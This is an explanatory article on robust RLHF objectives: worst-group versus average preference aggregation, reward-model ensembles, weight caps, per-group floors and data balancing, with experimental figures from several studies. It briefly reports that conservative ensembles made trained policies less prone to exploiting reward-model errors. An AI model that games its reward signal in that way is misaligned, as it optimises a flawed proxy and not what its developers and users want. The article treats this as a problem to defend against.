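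|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

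Training on the minimum raised the worst-off group's score in all six cases, and in three of them it did not lower the mean. The worst trade-off was for Llama on the country surveys, where the mean fell by 0.075 and the worst-off country gained only 0.014. The adaptive rule had a higher mean than the minimum in every case and beat training on the average on both measures in five of the six.

On the task of giving probabilities for the country surveys, training on the minimum did not even help the worst-off country for two of the three models. That country scored 0.808 with the minimum and 0.812 with the average for Gemma, and 0.801 and 0.802 for Llama. For Qwen, the minimum beat the average by 0.08 on both measures, but training on the average had left Qwen no better than before training, so a failed run may explain the gap.

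Helping the worst-off group requires little sacrifice when the groups want similar things. When a small model gets better at predicting one country's answers, it often gets better at predicting other countries' answers too. The running example doesn't have this overlap. Srewa and colleagues also used another model's predictions of each group's answers as the group's preferences, and gave all groups equal weight in the average. Their results therefore compare ways of combining scores and don't test whether a developer's plausible set was too wide.

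### Caution about the reward model

Researchers have more experience with the ensemble rules described earlier, which guard against errors in the reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised versions for RLHF in 2023. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste's team found that the cautious versions made policies less prone to exploiting the reward model's errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, but warned that all the models in an ensemble may share the same mistake. They also reported that using the lowest score can work worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the information lost by keeping only the lowest score.

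Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tested degrees of caution between these extremes. Their reward model has five output heads, and each gives a response both a score and a measure of its own uncertainty. The most confident head supplies the "nominal" reward. The training objective is

λ · (nominal objective) + (1 − λ) · (lowest objective over the heads),

where each objective includes the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. This has the same form as the contamination formula, with 1 − λ in place of θ.

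Yan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at six values of λ from 0 to 1 and tested it on knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic benchmarks. The table shows the gain in average accuracy over ordinary training (λ = 1).

| Training steps | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99% | 1.40% |
| 800 | 2.42% | 2.03% |

After 200 steps, using only the lowest objective (λ = 0) was best on a few benchmarks, but the mixtures did better on most. Yan and colleagues argue that optimizing only for the worst case tends to give mediocre results everywhere and depends too heavily on getting the uncertainty set right. After 800 steps, nearly every version with some caution beat ordinary training, which had begun to make the model worse at some tasks, including grade-school mathematics.

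Caution may have helped partly because it makes the model learn less from a bad signal. In a further experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the rewards with random numbers, and the model deteriorated. It deteriorated less when they used the lowest of the random numbers, and least when every reward was the same. The lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution varies about a third less than a single draw, so training on it changes the model less. Caution will also make the model learn less from a good signal, and on some benchmarks training on the lowest reward did progress more slowly at first than training on the highest.

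These results don't carry over directly to population weights, because a low score from one head may be an error, whereas B's low reward for X is a real preference.

### Robust training or balanced data?

Some of the benefit of training for the worst-off group may come from balancing the data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the best robust methods for classifiers with dropping examples from the larger groups or giving the smaller groups more weight. These two simpler methods matched the best accuracy on the worst group, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Knowing which group each example belonged to mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

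Balancing the groups isn't always enough. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) weighted each group inversely to its size on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and got lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group. *MixMax* (2024) searched for the best mixture of groups when training decision trees on tabular data. Its mixtures matched or beat balanced data in every setting and helped most where separate models for each group showed room for improvement.

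Whether any fixed weights can replace the worst-case objective depends on the available policies. Take X, its mirror image V, and a compromise that both groups rate at 4.5. If all weights are plausible and the developer must choose one response, the worst-case rule picks the compromise. No fixed weights would pick it, because X or V always has an aggregate reward of at least 5. But a language model can give X and V equally often, which gives both groups an average reward of 5, more than the compromise does. Ordinary training at the least favourable weights can then lead to the worst-case policy.

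These weights need not be equal, and the developer still has to find them. But because balancing takes so little effort, a robust method should have to outperform training on balanced data before anyone credits its more elaborate objective. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments described earlier did not clearly show such an improvement.

### Cheaper protection

The simplest remedy is to remove from the plausible set any weights that no evidence supports. In the running example, ruling out shares above three quarters is enough to avoid Z. But a set that is too small can exclude the true weights, and the worst-case rule then gives no guarantee.

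A cap on how much any group's weight can rise is useful when the evidence is vague. Suppose no group may count for more than twice its reference weight. Then D, the group that made up 1% of users and blocked an improvement for everyone else, can't have a weight above 2%, and the rule accepts the new version of Y. D could block it only if the cap were about 91 times the reference weight or higher. A cap also limits the effect of noise and exaggeration, since at most 2% of any error in D's estimated reward can reach the aggregate. However, if recruitment missed most of D's members and they actually make up 10% of users, a cap of 2 is too low.

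If the real worry is that some group will be badly served, the developer can set a floor for each group and maximise the average above it:

maximise, over π: R_w̄(π), subject to r_g(π) ≥ b_g for every group g.

Unlike the minimum, this objective fully counts improvements in the answers for groups already above their floors. The table shows the best policy in the running example for several floors on B's reward, with B's share at 0.3.

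| Floor for B | Best policy | Aggregate reward | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 6.6 | 0 |
| 3 | X and Y equally often | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Y | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 5.25 | Y and Z equally often | 5.95 | 0.65 |
| 5.5 | Z | 5.5 | 1.1 |

Raising the floor from 1 to 5 lowers the aggregate reward by 0.05 points for each point that B gains. Beyond 5, each further point B gains lowers it by 1.8 points, 36 times as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume linear rewards and prove that, in general, the best achievable average falls at an increasing rate as floors rise.

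They also show that setting floors is equivalent to giving some groups extra weight. The best policy under a set of floors also maximises a weighted sum in which group g has weight w_g + η_g, where η_g is zero for any group above its floor. In the example, η is 0.05 for B when the best policy mixes X and Y. The weights are then 0.7 for A and 0.35 for B, so B's effective share is one third. When the best policy mixes Y and Z, as it does with a floor of 5.25, η is 1.8 for B, and the developer is acting as if B made up three quarters of the population.

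Wojtowicz and colleagues applied one floor to each of 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. They measured how much better or worse off each person was than if the system had picked between responses at random. Maximising the average, an ordinary pooled fit and the strategyproof method each left some people worse off than random choice. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

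If floors are too high, no policy can meet them all. Floors can also reduce overall reward more when a group is small. A floor of 5 for B reduces it by 0.2 points if B's share is 0.3, but by 1.4 points if it is 0.1. Groups may exaggerate to appear below their floor, and a floor such as "at least 5" requires rewards with a meaningful zero. The developer can avoid this last problem by measuring each group against its own baseline, for example by requiring that nobody does worse than under random choice. But then what counts as harm depends on the baseline.

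The last remedy is to collect more data from the group with the lowest estimated reward. A fresh sample from that group gives an unbiased estimate of its reward. In the earlier case of ten equal groups, the new estimate would average 6 instead of 5.2, and the apparent problem would usually disappear. If the group really is badly served, the fresh sample will confirm it.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds this into training. In each round, its algorithm picks one group at random, favouring those with high losses, and draws any remaining samples from other groups in case one of them is doing worse than it seems. With m groups and a convex loss, getting within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss takes on the order of m · log(m)/ε² samples. Going from two groups to ten therefore multiplies the data needed by about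 17, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

Human labels can also go where AI-generated labels are least accurate. Ding and colleagues had a language model label most comparisons and used correct labels for the other 20%. They chose that 20% to favour a designated group and people whose preferences the model predicted badly. In tests with synthetic personas, this closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average performance between training on only AI labels and only correct labels. They also prove that maximising average label quality can leave one group with poor labels, even when the right group weights would meet every group's minimum requirement on the same budget.
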